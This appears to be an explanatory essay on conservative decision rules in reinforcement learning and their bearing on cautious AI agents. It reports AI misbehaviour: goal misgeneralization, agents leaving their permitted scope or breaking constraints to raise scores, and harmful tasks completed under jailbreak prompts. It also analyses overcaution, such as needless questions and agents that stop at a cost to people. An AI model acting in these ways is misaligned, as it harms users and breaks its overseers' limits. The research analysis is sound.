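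Galesloot and colleagues used a different kind of knowledge, a list of unsafe situations. They combined SPIBB with a shield that blocks actions that might lead to those situations, and ran each of four tasks 1,000 times with thresholds of only 3 to 7. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it at every dataset size. When data were scarce on a simulated frozen lake, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agents reached the goal, but the shielded agents stayed out of the holes while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions.

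Because the shield is based on the worst case, it may block a valuable action that carries only a small risk. The designer must also decide how much risk to accept. Galesloot and colleagues set the limit at 1% in the ghost maze and 20% in the other three tasks. They found it hard to choose one limit for all dataset sizes, because more data narrows the range of possible probabilities, and the shield then allows more actions.

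SPIBB's fallback also appears in games with several learning agents. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) trains each player's new strategy from shared records and copies that player's current mix of strategies where there are few records. The new strategy may not be the best reply to the other players, but apart from estimation error it should be no worse than the current mix.

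### Anchoring on the current policy

DeepSPI is a method by Delgrange and colleagues for agents that keep learning while they act. Its theory requires each update to multiply an action's probability by less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, an update can raise a probability by at most about 5% of its current value, so an action needs at least 77 updates to go from 1% to 50%. The working algorithm replaces this strict limit with a term that removes the incentive to make larger changes.

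DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP on 57 Atari games with added randomness. PPO is a standard algorithm that already limits each update, so that comparison is weak evidence on whether a limit is worthwhile. The comparison with DeepMDP is more informative. DeepMDP also trains the network to predict what happens next, but that extra training can push the policy outside the limit. DeepSPI's advantage over it suggests that keeping the whole update near the current policy does not lower scores in these games and may raise them.

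Anchoring on a baseline can help, as in a small maze where the agent usually enters an upper corridor and occasionally a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right is safe, while moving up brings a large reward in the upper corridor and a very large penalty in the lower. PPO's network represented the two end cells identically, so the best it could learn was to move right in both, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI's network represented them differently and earned about 8. However, a variant of DeepSPI that improved its policy only on experience generated by its own model of the games had a lower median score on Atari than either PPO or DeepMDP.

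Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, let the strength of the anchor vary from action to action. Their update is

$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{\hat A(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat A(a)$ is the estimated gain from taking action a instead of following the current policy π, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. The first fraction is the same shrinkage that Smith and Winkler used against the optimizer's curse, and β is the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from π. Suppose τ and β are both 1. One action has an estimated gain of 2 with $\sigma_a = 0.5$, and another has an estimated gain of 4 with $\sigma_a = 3$. The update multiplies the first action's weight by about 5 and the second's by only 1.5. Without shrinkage, the factors would be about 7 and 55.

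In small grid environments with artificial noise in the estimates, this update did better than every alternative tested, including methods that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty did not help. In Go on a 9 × 9 board, the update raised the playing strength of a modern AlphaZero-style program by 108 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the original. When the network also predicted the value of each move, the lead grew to 277 points, enough to win about 83% of games. The update also improved average results in ten simulated control tasks and in four tasks learned from fixed records.

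Oren and colleagues derive the update by treating closeness to the current policy as a prior over new policies, so a defender of expected utility could accept most of the reasoning. Unlike SPIBB, the update comes with no bound on how much worse a single trained policy might perform than the old one. The main results are averages, so they are good evidence that an anchor can speed up learning but weak evidence that it prevents bad runs.

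### A floor under the learner's earnings

A program that gathers its own data has to try unfamiliar options, and some of them will be worse than the default. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% behind what the current version would have earned. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. If option 0 is the default and $\mu_i$ is the average reward of option i, the program must satisfy

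$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

where $I_s$ is the option it picks in round s and α is the fraction it may lose. Savochkin's rule for mistake aversion has the same form, with the fraction k in place of 1 − α.

The program can try an untested option only when its lead over the floor is large enough to absorb the worst possible result. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the lead. An untested option might earn nothing, which would reduce the lead by 0.45, so the program has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. If α were 0.01, it would have to play the default 99 times.

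After that, the program works as follows in each round:

1. It calculates a range for each option's average reward, and selects the option with the highest upper end.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after playing that option, using the lower end of every range.
3. If the result is not negative, it plays the option. Otherwise it plays the default.

Wu and colleagues measure the cost of the floor by regret, which here means the total shortfall from always playing the best option. The floor itself is a comparison with the default. With K alternatives and n rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

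$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the price of the floor. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the square root of n by ten but hardly changes the second term, so the floor mainly slows learning at the start. Halving α doubles the price.

A simpler method plays the default until the budget could cover all the losses that learning might cause, and only then starts experimenting. This multiplies the usual loss from learning by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example, instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat theirs by more than the logarithmic factor in the worst case, even if the floor has to hold only at the end.

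In the simulations, the default earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α at 0.1, the program eventually performed almost as well as one without a floor. Trying all five options equally often would have averaged 0.46, just above the floor, so much of the early caution turned out to be unnecessary, though the program could not have determined this in advance.

The loss also depends on how good the default is, as it did in Laroche and colleagues' random environments. Each round spent building the budget loses the difference between what the best option and the default earn, which is 0.1 here. If the best option earned 0.9, each of those rounds would lose 0.4.

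This program deliberately collects data about unfamiliar options, so it becomes less cautious as it learns, whereas SPIBB never takes a little-known action more often than the baseline does. But the program's floor protects only the running total, so good earlier results can leave room for an option that turns out badly. That suits a company that needs a steady income much better than it suits a hospital, where good results for earlier patients do not make up for harm to a later one.

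## Whether training on worst-case regret prevents rare failures

Requiring a minimum total reward does little to prevent a failure that is rare in training and common afterwards. If a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. The mistake shows only when the cheese is somewhere else, and the mouse then navigates the maze well but still goes to the corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from a capability failure, in which new conditions, such as a change in image contrast, leave the agent unable to do anything useful.

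If the cheese is almost always in the corner of the maze, training for a high average return does little to stop a mouse from learning to seek the corner instead of the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues investigate whether minimax regret works better. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in any maze where the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that searches for high-regret mazes should keep placing the cheese elsewhere.

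### Two theorems about the wrong goal

A level is "telling" if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best return for the right goal. The theorems assume that on every other level, any policy best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. All returns lie between 0 and 1. Telling levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Because training is never perfect, the theorems cover any policy whose score is within a small margin ε of the best.

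The theorem about expected return shows that if α ≤ ε, some policy π pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and still satisfies

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon,\qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\beta C$$

where V is the average return for the right goal. The proof constructs such a policy. It always pursues the wrong goal, and on telling levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each telling level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If one training maze in 1,000 is telling, every deployed maze is telling, and C is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment.

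The theorem about minimax regret shows that if the largest regret of π is within ε of the smallest achievable, then

$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

for every possible mix of levels in deployment. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be best on every level, and the smallest achievable largest regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so at most ε on average, however common the telling levels become. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the highest, the bound becomes ε + δ.

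The comparison makes minimax regret look better than it should, because coming within 0.01 of the best return on the worst level is much harder than coming within 0.01 on average. A policy that loses more than C on every telling level loses more than αC on average in training. Maximising expected return to within ε therefore also rules out that policy once ε is no larger than αC, which is 0.0008 in the example. Maximising expected return perfectly would get every level right, provided that each level had some chance of appearing. The theorems are about the failures that imperfect training leaves in place, and they don't depend on a disagreement about which outcomes are better.

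The theorem about expected return shows that training can produce the wrong goal, not that it will. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with two different goals in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects to see which goals they had learned. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, and depended more on shape than on colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. This suggests that finding levels that expose a wrong goal late in training may not be enough, because the agent may already have a goal that further training only partly removes.

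### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorems in three tasks on 13 × 13 grids:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The telling levels have the cheese away from the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. The telling levels separate them.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Telling levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal wastes time hoarding keys.

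They varied the share of telling levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and compared random levels with two regret-based methods. Level replay stores high-regret levels for practice, and ACCEL also stores edited copies of them. Each method used one of two measures of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's latest average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other subtracts that average from the true best return, which a program calculates from the map.

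Random training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the right goal from a wrong one in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels did this, and some learned it at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. At that share, random training in the corner task encounters only about 16 such levels in 1.6 million. ACCEL encounters similarly few, but it can store them and fill its store with copies.

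Training longer on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish task, when one level in 1,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, random training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, random training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

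The thresholds depend on how the mouse's input represents the maze. In the main dish experiment, the input showed the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input showed each once, every method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. This fits Brown and Young's finding that conspicuous features shape what agents pursue.

Maximin gave no protection, because its adversary again tended to select unsolvable levels. In the corner task, mazes with the cheese walled off usually made up about 80% of the adversary's stored levels, compared with 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

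### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical measure did worse than random training. As an invented example, suppose the best possible return on a telling level is 2.8, but the mouse hoards keys, averages 2.0 and has never earned more than 2.1. The true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is only 0.1. An ordinary level where the mouse averages 2.3 and once earned 2.7 has an estimated regret of 0.4, so the adversary selects that level instead. Level replay misranks levels in the same way, but ACCEL also makes copies of the levels it wrongly selects, which probably explains why it did worse than level replay.

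Other estimates of regret have similar faults. One common estimate is the agent's highest return so far minus the return its network predicts. True regret should fall as the agent succeeds more often, but Rutherford and colleagues found that this estimate rose slightly with the success rate across 2,500 robot-navigation levels. They suspect the network predicts returns badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

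Another common estimate averages the occasions when an attempt goes better than the network predicted. Mead and colleagues point out that attempts on a hard level usually go worse than predicted. Their own estimate looks for chances that the agent had and lost. If the environment has no randomness and V(s) is the agent's true expected return from situation s, then

$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

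For example, suppose the agent expects a return of 0.2 at the start, reaches a position near the goal where its expected return is 0.7 after discounting, and then moves away. The level allows a return of at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.5, even if the agent earned nothing on that attempt. In practice, V is a network's estimate, and if it is too high, an unsolvable level can appear to have positive regret.

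A designer could also train a separate policy on each level to find out what is achievable. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation and that the separate policy may also fail on very hard levels. With limited computing power, the designer has to choose between estimating regret well and checking many levels.

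Failures that the regret estimates miss are also hard to catch in testing. Rutherford and colleagues judge a finished agent by its worst results on 10,000 random solvable levels, which is a stricter test than taking an average. But if only one level in 100,000 exposes a failure, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a level.

### What the developer has to supply

The theorems assume that the developer can generate telling levels, but not that anyone knows in advance which levels those are. Level replay stores only levels from its random generator, so it can't help if the generator never moves the cheese. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL learned the right goal even though the generator produced no telling levels. Allowing such edits is easy in a maze,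 where someone only has to let the program move the cheese, but much harder when nobody has thought of the feature that separates the two goals.

The reward must also be correct on telling levels, and designers are most likely to get it wrong in situations they didn't foresee. Regret-based training could make such an error worse. Suppose finding the cheese gives a reward of 1, but in one maze in 100,000 a bug gives a reward of 5 for pushing against a particular wall. Random training would probably never discover the bug. An adversary with access to the best achievable score would calculate a regret of at least 4 in that maze and keep training the agent on it until the agent learned to push the wall.

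### How training stalls

The mouse can see the whole maze, but many agents can't see everything that determines the best action, so even their best policy has some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that levels with unavoidable regret can come to make up most of the training.

The main example is a T-maze, where the agent reaches a junction and must turn left or right towards a goal it can't see. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Always turning left has a regret of 0 if the goal is on the left and 2 if it is on the right. Tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0, while the best policy gets 1, so the coin toss has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

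If the training levels also include ordinary mazes that pay at most 0.9, an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. Its largest regret is still the 1 from the T-maze, so it scores the same under minimax regret as an agent that solves them all. At equilibrium the adversary picks each version of the T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze, so the agent stops improving. An adversary that spreads its choices more evenly, as in the method of Monette and colleagues, gives the agent some practice on ordinary mazes, but it still favours levels where the agent has nothing left to learn.

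Stalled learning also undermines the guarantee against wrong goals. When the agent can't see everything about the level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in deployment grows from ε to ε + g. Here g is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve across all levels, minus the average regret that no policy can avoid in deployment. If the deployed levels are all ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The shortfall in those mazes can't exceed 0.9, so every policy satisfies the bound. An agent that ran to the corner of every ordinary maze would still satisfy minimax regret.

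### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to keep applying minimax regret to the levels that the adversary has neglected:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix what the policy does after any sequence of observations and actions that could occur on those levels.
3. Apply minimax regret to the remaining levels, changing the policy only where step 2 left it free.
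4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the agent keeps tossing a coin in the T-mazes, and the adversary moves on to the ordinary mazes, where the agent can reduce its regret to 0. The final policy still minimizes worst-case regret. The agent's regret on levels from earlier rounds does not change, and no round can raise its worst-case regret on the remaining levels, because it could always keep its previous policy.

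Step 2 is strict because applying minimax regret afresh at each point can destroy the original guarantee. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the signal, it earns $98 on average on either level. It would earn $100 if it knew the level, so its regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal arrives, so an agent that applies minimax regret afresh at that point would toss a coin. That policy's regret, measured from the start, is $100. The diner who planned to order rice and then chose the stir-fry reversed a plan in a similar way.

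At every point it can reach, the refined policy acts as if it were maximising expected return under some belief about the level, updated by Bayes' rule. But the adversary's choices determine those beliefs, so they don't reflect how common the levels are. The order of priority is also absolute, so if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze for its first few steps, the policy must act as it would in the T-maze, even if doing slightly worse there would let it do much better in the ordinary maze.

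Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure. It runs level replay for a set number of rounds and then starts a new store of levels, rejecting any level that looks to the agent exactly like one in an earlier store. The agent learns only from the parts of each attempt that differ from the earlier levels. ReMiDi trains the same network throughout, so later learning can still alter behaviour learned earlier.

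In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The correct lever was visible on some levels, where a right choice earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and hidden on others, where the rewards were 10 and −10. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 on the hidden levels, while the worst policy has a regret of only 2 on the visible ones. Ordinary level replay therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its agent failed when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent did equally well on the hidden levels and always chose correctly on the visible ones.

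ReMiDi also solved more ordinary mazes than level replay when half the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. In simulated robotics, some levels required walking despite disturbances, and others required guessing a hidden action for a very large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Level replay | Adversary that minimises return | ReMiDi |
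|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | **257** |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | **321** |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | **193** |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | **344** |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stalled learning, and acknowledge it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate estimates of regret keep the adversary from settling on the levels with the most unavoidable regret, so better estimates could make stalling more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations each earlier level could have produced. The researchers could work this out exactly in their tests, but that may be impractical in larger worlds.

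### Choosing a policy and choosing its practice

The evidence for using regret to find practice levels is stronger than the evidence for using it to choose between finished policies. In the mouse tasks, one policy is best on every level, so minimax regret and expected return agree on the ideal policy as long as every level has some probability. The regret-based methods usually did better because they gave the agent more practice on telling levels. Random training also worked once those levels were common enough. A defender of expected utility could therefore use regret to find these levels, train on them more often, and still judge the finished agent by expected return.

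To do that, the defender needs a believable prior over the levels met in deployment. If only one deployed maze in 100,000 exposed the mouse's wrong goal, that goal would reduce the average reward per maze by at most 0.00001 and would hardly matter. The failure is serious because the mix of levels changes after training, and the developer may not know how. Minimax regret has an advantage here because its guarantee covers every mix of the levels considered.

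The lever test is evidence against using plain minimax regret when no policy is best on every level. An agent that uses a visible answer has the same largest regret as one that ignores it, so minimax regret can't distinguish between them. Any prior that gives some probability to levels where the answer is visible favours the agent that uses it. The refinement fixes this, but a designer who adopts it no longer relies on largest regret alone.

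*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects training levels by learnability, an alternative to regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study of whether learnability prevents goal misgeneralization. It may not, because selecting for learnability passes over levels that the agent always fails. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese placed elsewhere, and the program would then skip the mazes that the mouse most needs to practise on.

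## What the rules imply for cautious AI assistants and agents

Even a well-trained agent will get requests that leave some details unspecified. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old files. It can delete them, ask the user first, or do nothing. Deleting is worth 10 if the user no longer needs the files and −100 if the user still needs them. Asking is worth 8 either way, because the interruption lowers the value by 2 and the agent can free the space elsewhere if the user says no.

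| Option | Files unneeded | Files needed | Largest regret | Smallest gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | 108 | −100 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 | **2** | **8** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The best option is worth 10 in the first column and 8 in the second. An assistant that follows minimax regret, maximin, or guaranteed improvement over doing nothing would choose to ask.

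If p is the probability that the files are unneeded, deleting has an expected utility of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This is above 8 only when p is above 108/110, or about 98.2%. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also asks, unless it is very sure the files are unneeded.

Suppose the agent puts p at 99% but is right only 95% of the time in such cases. It expects 8.9 from deleting, which is more than the 8 it would get by asking, so it deletes the files. On average it gets only 4.5. A defender of expected utility can say that the probability is wrong, not the rule, since an agent that used its actual success rate of 95% would ask. But a reliable record takes a long time to build. An agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 12% chance of making at most two mistakes in its first 100 deletions, which would make it look much more reliable than it is.

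If the developer knows only that the correct figure is between 95% and 99%, deleting has an expected value between 4.5 and 8.9. That is better than doing nothing under every prior in the range, so Bewley's inertia rule permits deleting. It also permits asking, and does not rank the two. Guaranteed improvement still selects asking, because asking is worth 8 and the expected value of deleting could be as low as 4.5.

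### What developers ask of their models

Two AI companies have published detailed guidance for cases like this. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* does the same for OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since revised it, including on October 29, 2026. Both documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully meet its own. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how well models follow the *Model Spec*.

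Neither company presents its guidance as a decision rule, so the second column here is an interpretation.

| Guidance | Closest rule | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: if two of the highest-level principles conflict, do nothing | Inertia rule, with doing nothing as the baseline | Whether the principles really conflict |
| OpenAI, 2025: if the user's goals or values are unclear to an agent, minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding | Expected utility, but counting only one kind of cost | Which costs are irreversible, and how probable they are |
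| OpenAI, 2025: if doubts remain, make reasonable assumptions whose results are acceptable in every plausible scenario | Savochkin's rule, which limits losses under every plausible prior | What is plausible and what is acceptable |
| OpenAI, 2025: stay within the agreed scope, even if leaving it seems better for the user | A fixed limit, with no weighing | What the scope covers |
| Askell and colleagues: point out other bugs in a user's code, but do not necessarily fix them | Status quo as the baseline for anything the user did not request | When a fix is welcome |
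| Askell and colleagues: count unhelpfulness as a real cost | Expected utility without an anchor | How large the cost is |

Under an instruction to minimise expected irreversible costs, deleting the files has an expected cost of 100(1 − p), while asking and doing nothing have none. Taken alone, the instruction therefore rules out deletion whenever there is any doubt, and it does not distinguish asking from doing nothing.

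In an OpenAI example, a user wants an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. Suppose the agent with the old files can also archive them, which is worth 9 if the files are unneeded and 7 if they are needed. An agent using minimax regret now archives, because its largest regret from doing so is 1. An agent using guaranteed improvement still asks, because asking is always worth at least 8, while archiving may be worth only 7. An expected-utility maximiser archives when p is between 50% and about 99.1%, so the overconfident agent, at 99%, also archives the files and averages 8.9 instead of 4.5. A reversible option can therefore protect the user from the agent's overconfidence without any change to the decision rule.

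Asking works only if the user reads the question. OpenAI warned that requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. If the user approves a share h of requests without reading them, asking averages 8 − 110h when the files are needed. An agent that requires guaranteed improvement over doing nothing stops asking and leaves the files alone once h is above about 7%, and one that uses minimax regret does so above about 16%. An expected-utility maximiser that correctly puts p at 95% keeps asking until h reaches about 64%, and then deletes the files without asking.

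An assistant can ask less often if it agrees on limits with the user at the start. In another of OpenAI's examples, an assistant that is about to book a business trip first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Any such agreement must include a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new agreement. The agreement also binds any agents to which the assistant delegates work. If each interruption counts as a loss of 2, an agent with 50 folders to clear loses 2 by asking once about the whole plan and 100 by asking about each folder. But a user who approves the whole plan may not check each folder.

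A fixed scope protects against overconfidence because it applies however confident the agent is, but it also keeps the agent from leaving the scope when doing so would help. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules for this reason. They think rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Deletion by an overconfident agent meets the first two conditions. They worry that training a model on a rigid rule can affect its behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to always recommend professional help, for instance, might learn to protect itself rather than the person it is talking to. However, they want Claude's commitment to human oversight to stay firm even when it is confident in its own reasoning.

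Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec moved the section on side effects from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override, though this may not change much in practice. A user with good backups could tell the agent to delete freely, which amounts to correcting the −100 in the table.

At the highest level, models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Without that instruction, an agent that thought it had a 50% chance of being in a test might halve the loss it expects from a wrong deletion. It would then need only 96.7% confidence to delete, instead of 98.2%.

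OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* aims for good judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. But the new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It tells the model not to treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. On this view, a 99% chance that the user would agree to the deletion does not give the model permission to delete.

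### Measuring both errors

A test that counts only harmful actions gives a perfect score to an agent that never does anything. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) has 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent can reach its objective only by leaving the permitted scope. Each task has one version that states the scope and one that doesn't. The version without a scope tests whether the agent has the skill to reach the objective, because an unskilled agent might otherwise look obedient. In the version with a scope, reaching the objective proves that the agent broke the limits. If the agent doesn't reach it, another AI agent judges whether it did anything out of scope. Because no task can be completed within scope, an agent that stops immediately gets a perfect score for adherence, so the benchmark can't detect excessive caution.

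*ScopeBench* gives an agent a task that it cannot finish without crossing a set limit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) instead gives agents harmless tasks with performance targets. Nobody tells the agent to break a constraint, but doing so improves its score. The benchmark tests whether agents break constraints they understand, as an agent might if it were scored on how much disk space it freed.

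Models also showed too little restraint in older tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports results from AgentHarm, which has 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. With such prompts, its refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%. These failures differ from deleting files unasked, because the user requested the harm.

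The survey also describes MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games in which agents trained to maximise reward behaved as if the ends justified the means. Steering the agents with a language model could improve both their performance and their ethics, so restraint does not always reduce performance. Unrequested actions also occur outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company observed during evaluations and in its own use of Claude.

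*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measured how well chat assistants ask clarifying questions. The average score was 24.2%. Four of the newest models at the time scored between 62.2% and 81.4%, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

Earlier studies reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found similar problems. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing information that a tool required instead of asking for it. Guessing is much more dangerous than asking an extra question when, for example, an agent has to choose which folder to delete.

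Researchers have also developed ways to measure needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures how often a model asks a question after it has everything it needs. On a separate set of tasks, the paper records how often the model asks about vague requests and how often it answers clear ones directly. *LHAW* (2026) flags repeated questions, questions that the task already answers, and sets of three or more questions that improve the result too little to justify their number.

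To judge which agent is better from these rates, someone must also estimate how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are clear and 100 are vague. One agent asks about 30% of the clear requests and 95% of the vague ones, and another asks about 5% and 80%. The first asks 225 more needless questions and 15 more necessary ones, so it is better only if failing to ask a necessary question is more than 15 times as harmful as asking a needless one. *AgentAbstain* has a useful design for measuring both errors because it pairs cases where an agent should hold back or ask with matched cases where it should act.

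### Whether doing nothing is neutral

Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and that the risks of too much caution are as real to Anthropic as the risks of harm. The file example leaves out these risks of caution because it values doing nothing at zero. Suppose instead that the disk is about to fill up, which would stop a clinic's booking system, and nobody is available to answer questions. Doing nothing is now worth −50 whether or not the files are needed, and deleting is still worth 10 or −100.

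An agent that requires a guaranteed improvement over doing nothing leaves the files alone, because deleting them could be worse by 50. Maximin gives the same result. Minimax regret favours deleting them, because the largest possible regret is 50 for deleting and 60 for doing nothing. Expected utility also favours deleting if the probability that the files are unneeded is above about 45%. The agent's inaction harms the patients who can't book appointments, but the baseline rule treats their loss as the starting point. The objection to privileging a default therefore also applies to an agent that stops.

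One reply is that inaction is usually easier to reverse. If the agent leaves the files in place, the user can still delete them later, and a person whose request the agent refuses can often ask again or go elsewhere. This argument works well for an ordinary clean-up but poorly for the clinic, where waiting also does irreversible harm. Reversibility is a better reason to find an action that people can undo than to do nothing. OpenAI's suggestions include making a backup and doing a trial run before an irreversible step.

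Another reply is that if the user approves the deletion, the decision was made by someone who had the authority to make it and is accountable for the result. An agent that deletes files without permission may wrong the user even if the files turn out to be useless, whereas a needless question only wastes time. A defender of expected utility can include this wrong in the table. If it lowers the value of deleting by at least 2, deleting is worth at most 8, so asking is at least as good however confident the agent is. But whoever designed the agent to stop is also accountable for the people it fails to help, and a user's approval means little if the user never reads the question.

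The case for caution is also stronger when many copies of one model are running. Suppose 1,000 users each have a similar folder of old files. If 1,000 human assistants judged the folders independently and each was right 95% of the time, they would make about 50 mistakes, almost always between 30 and 70. Copies of a model share weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that all the copies are right and a 5% chance that all 1,000 users lose files they need.

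The average is 50 mistakes in both cases, so correlation does not matter to someone who adds up the users' utilities. It matters if a mass loss is worse than the same number of separate losses, perhaps because there are too few people to repair the damage. If each loss in a mass failure lowers utility by 200 instead of 100, deleting averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5 per user, which is worse than doing nothing. The confidence needed to delete without asking rises from 98.2% to about 99.0%. Asking also makes the errors less correlated, because 1,000 people answer for themselves.

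Correlation can also make excessive caution more harmful. If 1,000 clinics use the same model and every copy stops when a disk fills up, all their booking systems fail together, and patients can't turn to another clinic. A developer can limit both kinds of mass failure by releasing a new model to a few users first. If every copy would wrongly delete the files, the loss is 10 × 100 = 1,000 in a trial with ten users, compared with 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 in an immediate release to everyone. The trial helps only if those ten users notice the missing files before the other 990 get the model.
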